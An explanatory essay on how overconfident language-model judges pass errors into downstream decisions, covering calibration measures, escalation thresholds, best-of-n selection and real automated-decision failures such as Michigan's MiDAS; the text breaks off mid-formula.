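# Overconfident AI judges and the errors they pass on to later decisions

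## Automated judges and what their confidence is supposed to mean

An automated judge is a language model that evaluates output, usually text or code from another language model. It may score the output, pass or fail it, or choose the better of two. Companies and researchers turned to judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work poorly when a question has many good answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of the practice. In it, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

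In many pipelines, software now acts on the judge's verdict without a person reading it. This can be tolerable if the judge also reports its confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that the operator takes as the probability that the verdict is right. The pipeline then acts on high-confidence verdicts and sends the rest to a person. This fails if the confidence numbers are too high, because the pipeline then acts on wrong verdicts that should have gone to a person.

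### A verdict and a number

Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 judges answers from two chatbots. A user asks what happens when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds, and then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B gives the same example, an increase in the money supply, three times in slightly different words. Vicuna-13B writes a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 calls LLaMA's answer repetitive and Vicuna's "relevant and accurate", and picks Vicuna's.

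That is surely the right verdict, but GPT-4's explanation does not mention an error in Vicuna's answer, which includes the claim that bond purchases may drive mortgage rates up, when they normally push rates down. A confidence figure covers only the verdict, so it does not guarantee that the accompanying explanation is sound.

GPT-4's reply in this example includes no confidence score. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) prompted their judges to return the better output, a confidence score from 0 to 100, and an explanation. Suppose a judge given this prompt picks Vicuna's answer with a confidence of 95. We can check that score only across many verdicts, because each verdict is either right or wrong. About 95% of the verdicts given a score of 95 should be right.

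On questions of taste, a judge usually counts as right when it agrees with the majority of several human annotators. JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult answer pairs that appears repeatedly in this literature, uses a stricter standard, since each pair has one objectively correct answer and one that is subtly wrong.

The bond example is a pairwise choice. This format suits questions with no absolute scale, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred. The order of the answers can also affect the result. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent result in only 65% of cases, and they recommend asking once in each order and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. Sometimes there is no second answer to compare, which is why Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) studied scores instead in *Simpler Is Better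 for Autograders*.

A scoring judge reads one answer and rates it on a scale, usually using a written rubric. Dev and colleagues tested five ways of setting up such a judge and found that a single plain rubric beat the more elaborate ones. Scores can miss small differences between answers, and they may shift when the operator changes the judge model. They also make "right" harder to define. If the human grader gives a 7 and the judge gives an 8, someone has to decide whether that counts as an error before the judge's confidence has any meaning.

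In the pass-or-fail format, the judge checks an answer against a requirement. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of a customer-support agent that handles a refund, with requirements such as "Resolution was clearly explained". The team then combines the results, requiring either that every check pass or that a weighted total reach a threshold. So even a score often becomes a pass or a fail when something depends on it.

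Any of these judges may also receive a reference solution. GPT-4 judged ten mathematics questions, each with the answers shown in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution and in 3 of 20 with one.

Tian and colleagues tried three ways of measuring a judge's confidence. They had the judge write a number; they asked it the same question ten times and took the share of replies that agreed with the majority; and they read off the probability that the model assigned to the letter of its chosen answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's internal probabilities can be trustworthy when the numbers it writes are not, or the reverse. Because these measures are not interchangeable, an audit of a judge's confidence has to start by identifying which one the pipeline uses.

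### Accept or escalate

A pipeline that uses confidence to decide which verdicts need a second look works like this:

1. The judge reads the case and returns a verdict.
2. The judge, or software that reads its probabilities, attaches a confidence.
3. The pipeline compares the confidence with the acceptance threshold, a figure that the operator chose beforehand.
4. At or above the threshold, the pipeline accepts the verdict automatically. Below it, the pipeline escalates the case to a person or to a stronger judge.
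5. The resulting verdict feeds a downstream decision, for instance whether to keep a text in a training set.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) define the output for a case x as the judge's verdict f(x) if its confidence c(x) is at least a threshold λ, and as no verdict otherwise. They also use several judges in sequence, starting with the cheapest, each with its own threshold. If no judge reaches its threshold, the case gets no verdict and can be passed to a person.

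*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies JEV, a commercial judge that returns a verdict and a probability for each permitted answer, but no text. JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 verdicts, compared with about 12 dollars for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 4,850 benchmark cases, a threshold of 0.9 would accept 3,744 of JEV's verdicts and escalate 1,106. JEV was right on 94.7% of the cases it would accept and GPT-6 on 94.4%, so using GPT-6 for those cases would not have improved accuracy. On the cases that would be escalated, GPT-6 was right 75.0% of the time and JEV 67.7%.

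Even at its best, this arrangement leaves 198 accepted errors, which are wrong verdicts that go through without review. (Some of them are faults in the benchmark's labels rather than in JEV's verdicts.) Escalated cases here also go to another model, not to a person. After step 4, nothing in the scheme distinguishes an accepted error from a correct verdict.

The idea of letting a classifier decline uncertain cases is much older than language models. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may do this, which is to reject a case if the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold and classify it otherwise. Rejected cases typically went to manual classification. The rule is optimal only if the system has the exact probabilities, a condition examined in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification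 Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000). If the estimates are too high for one class and too low for another, no single threshold separates the cases as well as the true probabilities would. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field that grew from Chow's work, makes the more general point that a decision to reject based on the predictor's own confidence is only as good as that confidence.

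### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. For a judge with perfect calibration, at every confidence level p,

P(verdict is right | confidence = p) = p.

A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy. Even an accurate model can be overconfident. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small, older image classifier, with ResNet, a much deeper one. ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while LeNet's average confidence matched its accuracy. They partly attribute this to training, because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training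 loss by raising its confidence.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on hard tests, while on easy tests their confidence fell substantially short of their accuracy. A judge that shows no overconfidence on routine cases may therefore be badly overconfident on difficult ones.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones, regardless of the confidence values themselves. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

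Two hypothetical judges each return 1,000 verdicts and are right on 900. The flat judge reports 0.90 confidence in every verdict. The selective judge reports 0.99 confidence in 800 verdicts, of which 792 are right, and 0.54 in the other 200, of which 108 are right. Of its 100 errors, 92 are among those 200. A third, inflated judge returns the same verdicts as the selective judge but reports 0.92 confidence wherever the selective judge reports 0.54.

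| Judge | Accuracy | Average confidence | AUROC | Accepted at 0.9 | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 90% | 0.900 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Selective | 90% | 0.900 | 0.90 | 800 | 8 |
| Inflated | 90% | 0.976 | 0.90 | 1,000 | 100 |

The flat judge is perfectly calibrated, since it gives every verdict a confidence of 0.90 and is right 90% of the time. But it lacks discrimination, because its confidence is the same whether a verdict is right or wrong. No threshold can make up for that, since the pipeline must either accept all its verdicts or escalate them all. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use a similar pair of models, each right 90% of the time, and call the property that separates them calibration, which isn't quite right even by their own definition.

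The inflated judge has the opposite problem. It ranks its verdicts exactly as well as the selective judge does, but it is overconfident, and all its errors pass a threshold of 0.9. An operator with enough labelled cases to see the problem can easily fix it by raising the threshold to 0.95, which gives the same result as the selective judge, with 8 accepted errors and 200 cases for review.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful for deployment than calibration, while Li and colleagues hold that this kind of pipeline needs the ranking of errors. The table suggests that each view is right for different operators. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.9 because 90% accuracy seems good enough is relying on calibration. One who sets it by checking labelled cases can tolerate inflated confidence scores,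 as long as the ranking is good and future cases resemble the ones already checked.

With real judges, too, two confidence measures can be similarly calibrated but differ in how well they identify errors. Jung and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo choose between summaries, and measured its confidence using both the model's internal probability and a number it wrote down. Its verdicts matched the human majority 76% of the time, and both confidence measures differed from accuracy by about 0.19 to 0.20 on average. But the AUROC was 0.731 for the internal probability and 0.548 for the written number. Someone who checked only accuracy and calibration would have considered the two measures equivalent, even though the written number was hardly better than chance at identifying errors.

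Sometimes both properties fail together. Li and colleagues asked three judges, without giving them a reference text, whether general prose responses contained hallucinations (invented facts). The judges agreed with the human labels on 53.5% to 56.0% of 200 responses, close to chance, but their average confidences were between 0.91 and 0.96. JEV's AUROC was 0.498. A high confidence threshold offers no protection on such a task, and an operator could not tell this from the confidence figures.

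### What overconfidence is said to cause

Tian and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in August 2025, tested 14 models on JudgeBench and found that most were overconfident where their confidence was highest. In their introduction, they say that overconfident judges may pass on errors undetected, and that they erode the efficiency automated evaluation is meant to bring and complicate later decisions.

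Tian and colleagues measured the judges' overconfidence but asserted its consequences without testing them. In one experiment, another model combines several judges' verdicts into a final verdict, but no experiment follows a wrong verdict into a downstream task such as data filtering or counts the hours that reviewers spend. For the consequences, they cite a survey of the field, and elsewhere in the paper they remark that research has paid too little attention to how calibration affects downstream tasks. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) and *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) both cite the paper for its measured finding that judges are overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense state that overconfident mistakes propagate through chains of AI agents, but theirs is a position paper with no new experiments.

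The three consequences remain plausible, but each needs its own evidence because one can occur without the others. An error that nobody detects takes up no reviewer's time. If anything, an overconfident judge escalates fewer cases than a calibrated one would, so its pipeline looks cheaper. The saving shrinks only when the operator learns of the problem and adds checks, or pays later to undo the damage. The downstream harm also depends on the decision. One bad text among a hundred thousand training examples may change nothing, but wrongly approving even a single refund costs money.

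## Listing the decisions that rest on a judge's verdicts

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on the decision that uses it, so an operator needs to know which decisions use a judge's verdicts before testing the judge. One verdict often has several uses. Suppose a judge marks each conversation with a company's support chatbot as resolved or unresolved. Software closes the tickets marked resolved, a product manager tracks the weekly share of resolved conversations, and an engineer keeps the resolved ones as training examples for the chatbot's next version. The manager may be able to tolerate an error rate that is far too high for the engineer's training data.

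The simplest way to find the decisions that rest on a judge's verdicts is to look for every program, dashboard and spreadsheet that reads the stored verdicts. For each one, the operator should write down the question the judge answered, the action that follows, who takes it, what the action requires from the judge, and how anyone would learn that a verdict was wrong.

This search will miss some judges because nobody calls them judges. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, list safety filters that block a model's output, scorers that pick documents for a model to read, routers that send a question to one model or another, and reward signals in training. None of the 49 studies they reviewed had audited such a component. Li and colleagues would count anything that scores, filters or ranks clinical content as a judge,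 which seems a good rule outside medicine too.

| Use | Example | What it needs from the judge | Who acts | When an error could surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject one case | Approving a refund | A trustworthy probability at the threshold | Software | When a customer complains or an accountant checks |
| Pick the best of several answers | Sending a user one of four drafts | Correct ranking within one prompt | Software | Rarely, since nobody sees the other drafts |
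| Compare systems by average score | Releasing a new version | Known error rates for each system | Release manager | After the release, if at all |
| Monitor a live system | Warning that failures are rising | Error rates that stay the same over time | Engineer on duty | When someone reads the flagged conversations |
| Filter or reward training data | Keeping solutions marked correct | Few errors among what is kept | Training software | After training, in the new model's behaviour |

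### Single cases and live monitoring

Suppose a wrongly approved refund costs a company $40 and a human check costs $2. Accepting an approval that has a probability p of being right costs (1 − p) × $40 on average, so a check saves money only when p is below 0.95. The company therefore sends approvals to a person when the judge's confidence is below 0.95 and accepts the rest. If only 80% of the approvals the judge gives with 0.95 confidence are right, accepting each one costs $8 on average, so the $2 check would have saved money. Overconfidence well below the threshold doesn't cause this loss, because a person checks those cases anyway.

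Complaints are a poor guide to how often the software decides refunds wrongly, because they will probably come from customers it wrongly refuses and not from those it pays by mistake.

Production monitoring often uses a judge's verdicts both to decide single cases and to track the failure rate. A judge might read a sample of each day's conversations and mark the failures. If software suspends an account because of one alarming conversation, that decision needs a reliable probability, like other decisions about single cases. If an engineer only watches the daily failure rate, the judge can be wrong fairly often as long as its error rate stays the same from day to day. For example, if failures double, a judge that always misses a third of them will still mark twice as many.

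Such a chart becomes unreliable when the judge changes. The failure rate may jump because the chatbot got worse or because the provider updated the judge's model, and the chart looks the same either way. In the healthcare review, Li and colleagues note that providers often update their models silently, and they found no study that checked whether a judge's performance stayed stable over time. They recommend regularly rerunning a fixed set of cases with known answers and raising an alert if the results move more than 5% from the baseline.

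### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-n selection, a model writes several answers and a judge picks one, which can often improve the result. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this method on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate answers: two from the same Llama model, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the pipeline picked the answer with the highest score, breaking ties at random. A reference score supplied with the dataset stood in for each answer's true quality.

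The main result is the share of the possible gain that the judge captured:

captured gain = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best possible pick − random pick),

where each term is the average reference score of the answers picked that way. A judge no better than chance captures 0%, and one that always finds the best answer captures 100%.

Across all answers, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would find acceptable. But GPT-5 captured only 21.0% of the possible gain. It found the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random pick.

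The overall correlation is misleading because it mixes two abilities. When a hard prompt gets four poor answers, both the judge and the reference score all four low, which raises the correlation but doesn't help in choosing among them. Landesberg separates the two abilities by splitting each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. The correlation between the judge's deviations and the reference's was 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's, which implies that differences within prompts contribute only about 0.06 of the overall 0.47.

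Ties made the problem worse, because GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values on its 100-point scale and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. If four answers have true scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, the pipeline picks one at random, and the average true score of its pick is 0.74.

Asking for a direct comparison removes most of these ties. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5 captured 21.1% of the possible gain when it scored each answer alone and 61.2% when it saw both and chose one. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference ranked one answer higher, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could often detect differences that its scores did not show. The 61.2% is slightly inflated because 500 of the pairs set an ordinary answer against a deliberately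 unhelpful one.

The advantage also disappeared when there were four answers to choose from. Landesberg had two judges compare every pair among the four. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12.3% of the gain this way, against 26.2% with plain scores, and GPT-5 captured 68.6% against 79.8%. Both used at least twice as many tokens as with plain scores. But I would not choose a format based on these tests, because they covered only 100 and 40 prompts and GPT-5's 79.8% is very far from the 21.0% in the main test.

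Other judges did better or worse on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Captured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The 21.0% therefore applies to only one judge, a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, and current models may well capture more. But for every judge in the table, the overall correlation was higher than the correlation within prompts. The overall correlation also depends heavily on the candidate answers. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the main test's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, though GPT-5 had become no better at telling similar answers apart. In a pilot where all four answers came from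 one model, as they usually do in practice, GPT-4.1-mini had an overall correlation of 0.70 but captured only 2.2% of the gain, although that figure is very rough because the pilot had only 24 prompts.

Landesberg suggests that selection becomes useful at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4, but this is a loose rule of thumb. Landesberg also estimates a captured gain of 25% at a correlation of 0.17, yet GPT-5 captured less than that at 0.27. An operator with labelled answers should measure the captured gain directly, on candidates like those the pipeline produces.

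Best-of-n selection doesn't need calibrated scores as long as the judge inflates all candidates' scores equally. If a judge adds ten points to every score, the same answer wins. Landesberg's data support this. Adjusting the five judges' scores with a rule that preserved their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average and changed the captured gain by about −0.3 percentage points. Unequal inflation does affect selection, since a judge that overrates long answers will pick too many of them. When inflation is equal, calibration matters only if the pipeline may also reject all four answers, because the score must then show whether the best one is good enough.

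Selection can still fail unnoticed, for much the same reason that overconfident verdicts do. The operator sees a good aggregate figure and assumes that the judge has the property the decision depends on. In this test, the adjustment improved the figure that teams usually check but left the choices as poor as before. Users are also unlikely to report the problem, because they never see the rejected answers.

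### Comparing systems before a release

A release check usually compares averages. A team might run the current and new versions of a chatbot on the same 500 prompts, have a judge pass or fail each answer, and release the new version if its pass rate is higher. Individual errors matter little if they affect both versions equally, and a team that knows the judge's error rates can correct the averages. Landesberg accepts overall agreement as a suitable measure for this use but warns that a biased judge can distort the ranking.

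A judge can rank two versions of a model in the wrong order if it passes more of one version's wrong answers than the other's. Suppose version A answers 80% of prompts correctly and version B answers 75%. The judge passes 95% of correct answers from either version, but it passes 10% of A's wrong answers and 40% of B's, perhaps because B writes more persuasively. A's pass rate is therefore 78% and B's is 81%, so the team releases the worse version. A larger test set wouldn't correct the ranking, and it would make the team more confident in it.

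A search engine's ranker is the component that orders its results. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) found that language-model judges were significantly biased towards rankers that were also built on language models. A company that replaces an older ranker with one of these could see its scores improve because of this bias alone.

Even when a judge has no known bias, its margin of error can be larger than the improvement a team hopes to find. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues had thirteen judges grade answers from nine models, and even the best judges' scores differed from human ones by up to 5 points. A team may learn from its users that it released a worse version, but it will probably never learn that it wrongly held back a better one.

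### Choosing what a model learns from

Some teams use verdicts to build training data, for example by keeping the solutions that a judge marks as correct. Such a filter must avoid keeping bad solutions, but it can discard good ones because a model can usually write more. A judge's overall accuracy may be a poor measure of how often it accepts bad solutions.

In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, AICET, an education-technology centre at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 judges on valid and invalid feedback. The judges recognised valid feedback over 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. Suppose a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% filters 1,000 pieces of feedback, 100 of them invalid. It keeps 864 valid pieces and 75 invalid ones. Its verdicts are right 89% of the time, but filtering reduces the invalid share only from 10% to 8%.

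Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 14 at catching invalid feedback, at 53.5%, and the worst at recognising valid feedback, at 83.8%. In the same example, it would be right only 81% of the time, but just 5.8% of the feedback it kept would be invalid. An operator who chose between the two judges by accuracy would get the worse filter. A judge that passed everything would be right 90% of the time, more often than either. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), an evaluation of 21 judges, makes the general criticism that the usual agreement figure does not correct for chance and so overstates how well judges discriminate.

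Many filters also use confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a filter based on miscalibrated confidence selects the wrong examples. That is true of a filter that keeps everything with confidence above 0.9, but one that keeps the most confident tenth only needs the confidence scores to rank the examples well.

A judge's score can also serve as a reward that a model is trained to increase. This training depends on differences between answers to the same prompt, so Landesberg expects it to have the same weakness as best-of-n selection, but did not train a model to test this. Errors in filters and rewards appear late, in the finished model's behaviour, when they are hard to trace to particular verdicts.

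### Judges in healthcare

Most AI judges in published medical research only evaluate outputs. Li and colleagues screened 11,727 publications for their healthcare review and included 49 studies. In 37 of them, the judge scored or compared outputs without influencing any training. In nine it was part of a multi-agent system, and in three it supplied a training reward. Only one judge had reached production, and four were prototypes. Actual use may be higher, since a hospital or software company can deploy a judge without publishing a paper about it.

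The researchers did little to check these judges. Thirteen of the 49 studies involved no human experts, and the other 36 had a median of three. Thirty-six of the 49 did not test for bias. GPT models served as judges in 36 studies. This is a particular problem when another GPT model wrote the text, because the two may share gaps in their medical knowledge. A judge with the same gap accepts the error, so the usual agreement figures cannot reveal it.

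None of the studies examined whether the judge had, or properly used, information about the individual patient. A discharge summary can read well and still contradict the patient's medication list. A judge that sees only the summary can't detect the contradiction, however well calibrated it is on its test set.

Agreement with experts also varied by task, from 0.82–0.93 on structured documentation to 0.47–0.71 on complex reasoning. Disagreement among the experts can lower these scores even when the judge is not at fault. In one reviewed benchmark, a panel of judges had an agreement score of 0.47 with clinicians, while the clinicians' score with each other was only 0.43.

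MedJUDGE, the framework that Li and colleagues propose in the healthcare review, sorts uses into three tiers by their effect on patients. Tier A covers research and teaching. Tier B covers support work such as quality checks on clinical notes, where a person must verify the output before anyone uses it in care. Tier C covers uses that directly inform care, such as triage or medication alerts. Requirements get stricter with each tier, though nobody has yet validated the proposed numerical limits in practice. The tiers are useful for an inventory because they depend on how people use the judge. A judge that checks summaries moves from B to C if the hospital stops having a clinician read them, even though the model and its accuracy are unchanged.

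### When automated verdicts went wrong in bulk

Michigan's unemployment agency had an officially documented case of software acting on verdicts without review. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency used a system called MiDAS to identify people who had claimed benefits fraudulently and to assess penalties. MiDAS was not a language model. The official reviews do not mention confidence scores, so the case is evidence about acting automatically on wrong verdicts, but not about overconfidence.

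*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) covers 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings made by computer alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. It was refunding more than $20.8 million. The 93% error rate often given in news reports, such as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), came from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

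In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. So the system may often have identified an overpayment correctly but wrongly labeled it fraud, and the penalty was based on the fraud finding.

One cause was that the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, according to its earlier progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have done both at the same time. This practice accounted for 72% of the reversals in a batch of cases that staff had also handled, which suggests that staff involvement gives limited protection when staff rely on the same faulty figures as the computer. Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System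 Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also point to a fault in importing data, which left the system without information it needed.

Appeals revealed only a small part of the problem. Of the findings from the period, 4,955 were resolved through appeals and 62,784 were never appealed. The agency's percentages imply that about 70% of the unappealed findings were wrong, so an operator who assumed that an unappealed finding was correct would have been wrong about most of them.

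Even an appeal could be slow. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes the case of Grant Bauserman, who collected unemployment benefits until March 2014. In December 2014 the agency accused him of misleading it and demanded $19,910. He protested before the deadline, but the agency seized his tax refund the following June. It declared its findings void on September 30, 2015, almost ten months after the accusation, and later returned the money.

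A more recent case does involve a language model. In April 2025, officials of DOGE, a US government cost-cutting office, cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. The federal court opinion in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) describes how one official gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He did not define DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. The official put the answers into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose which grants to cancel. The agency's acting chairman received these lists without learning that ChatGPT had written the reasons. When lawyers later showed him examples, he disagreed with several.

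The court ruled against the government because the grant cancellations violated constitutional rights and DOGE had no authority to make them. The court did not measure ChatGPT's error rate. How many cancellations depended on ChatGPT's answers is unclear, since the officials also used keyword searches and their own judgement, and spared only about 40 grants awarded under the previous administration. But the question put to ChatGPT was a poor basis for the decision, because a project can "relate at all" to diversity without being the kind of project the officials had orders to stop funding. Even a correct yes therefore did not justify a cancellation. The first 27 documents that the government gave the court did not mention ChatGPT, and its role was revealed only after the court ordered a fuller record.

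## Measuring whether a judge's confidence matches its accuracy

Approving refunds at a confidence of 0.95 makes sense only if about 95% of those approvals are right. An operator can check this by comparing the judge's confidence with how often its verdicts are right. A person or an automatic check, such as a software test, must first label each verdict right or wrong. The confidence figure can come from three methods, which often give different results.

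### Three ways to get a confidence figure

The simplest method is to ask the judge to state its confidence as a number along with its verdict. This adds only a few tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) to the reply and works with any model. Tian and colleagues did this at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how much a model's replies vary, so at zero the same case should produce nearly the same number each time.

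The confidence levels that models state tend to bunch together. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how models update probabilities, cites a 2024 finding by Xiong and colleagues that these levels mostly fall between 80% and 100% and are usually multiples of 5. In Tian and colleagues' figures for GPT-4.1, about 74% of verdicts had a stated confidence within 15 points of either 0% or 100%, 38% within 10 points and 1% within 5. Nearly all of these were presumably near 100%, since a judge choosing between two answers has little reason to report less than 50%. An operator who raised the threshold for accepting verdicts from 90% to 95% would therefore go from accepting over a third of them to almost none.

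A judge that assigns scores can express its confidence as a range around each score. In one of Landesberg's tests, the judge gave 95% intervals, but only 74% of them contained the reference score.

Repetition measures confidence by running the judge several times and taking the majority's share of the replies, so the judge doesn't have to write a number. Tian and colleagues used ten runs at a temperature of 0.7. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, which would raise the 12 dollars per 1,000 verdicts quoted earlier for GPT-6 Astra to about 120 dollars. Landesberg simulated a cheaper variant for picking the best of four answers. Scoring every answer five times took 20 calls per prompt and raised the share of correct picks from 48.4% to 51.4%. Repeating only the top two scores, and only when they were close, gave 51.0% with an average of 7.7 calls.

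Repetition measures only consistency, so a judge that makes the same mistake ten times gets a confidence of 1.0. Identical repeats can also make a judge look more consistent than it is, because they never vary the wording of the question. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared how often 25 judges agreed with themselves when the request was repeated and when it was reworded. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks. The largest drop was 0.181, on a task that used an ordered scale, and the next largest was 0.057.

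The third method reads the probabilities that the model computes before it writes each token. If the judge must answer A or B, and the model's raw scores for those two letters are a and b, then

p(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b),

and the confidence is the larger of p(A) and p(B). A lead of 3 in the raw score, for example, gives a confidence of 0.95. This needs only one call and gives a finely graded number, but many providers no longer supply the probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists what recent models return. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5 doesn't return them. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 do so only in some configurations.

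Token probabilities can also be close to 1 for wrong verdicts. If a judge reasons before it answers, the reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the model writes the final letter, so the probability of that letter mostly reflects how well it fits the preceding text. *VERDI* (2026), which proposes a different confidence measure, notes that the reasoning behind a wrong verdict often contradicts that verdict even when the token probability is near 1.

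On a rating scale, the probability of a single token can understate a judge's confidence. *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the token probability of the verdict as the confidence of six general-purpose judges. On one set of 80 questions, this confidence averaged 0.65 when the judges rated an answer from 0 to 9 and 0.80 when they compared two answers. GPT-4o's average for ratings was only 0.42. But a judge that splits its probability between 7 and 8 may be fully confident that the answer is good enough. If the pipeline passes everything rated 5 or higher, the operator should add up the probabilities of ratings 5 to 9.

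### From verdicts to a calibration figure

The usual first step is to sort the labelled verdicts into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident judge's points lie below it. The same comparison works as a table. Here is one for a hypothetical judge with 200 labelled verdicts:

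| Average confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of verdicts × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.85 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.060 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

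where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. The last column adds up to 0.115, so the judge's confidence is off by 11.5 percentage points on average. Papers often write this as an ECE of 11.5.

ECE gives the size of the calibration error but not its direction, so an underconfident judge can have the same ECE as an overconfident one. It also averages over all verdicts, while an operator who accepts every verdict with confidence above 0.9 cares mainly about the last row, where the gap is 0.15 and one accepted verdict in five is wrong.

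The choice of bins also affects the ECE. Suppose a judge gives 50 verdicts with a confidence of 0.82 and is right on 92% of them, then gives another 50 with a confidence of 0.88 and is right on 78%. If the two groups are in separate bins, the ECE is 0.10. If they share one bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the errors cancel and the ECE is zero. Some researchers use adaptive bins, which each hold the same number of verdicts. This avoids nearly empty bins, but errors within a bin can still cancel.

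Small samples push ECE up because chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated judge returns 20 verdicts at a confidence of 0.75, their accuracy will typically differ from 0.75 by about 0.08. An ECE of 0.08 from a few dozen cases is therefore not evidence of poor calibration.

The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

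Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)².

A lower Brier score is better. A wrong verdict at 0.95 confidence adds 0.9025 to the sum of squared errors, while one at 0.60 adds 0.36, so confident errors raise the score most. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that reporting the overall accuracy for every verdict brings ECE close to zero, whereas the Brier score is lowest when the confidence equals the true probability in each case. The judge in the table is right on 146 of its 200 verdicts, or 73%. Used as reported, its confidence values give a Brier score of 0.205, slightly worse than the 0.197 it would have scored by reporting 0.73 every time.

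They still contain some information, as the judge's AUROC shows. As a formula, this ranking measure is

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong),

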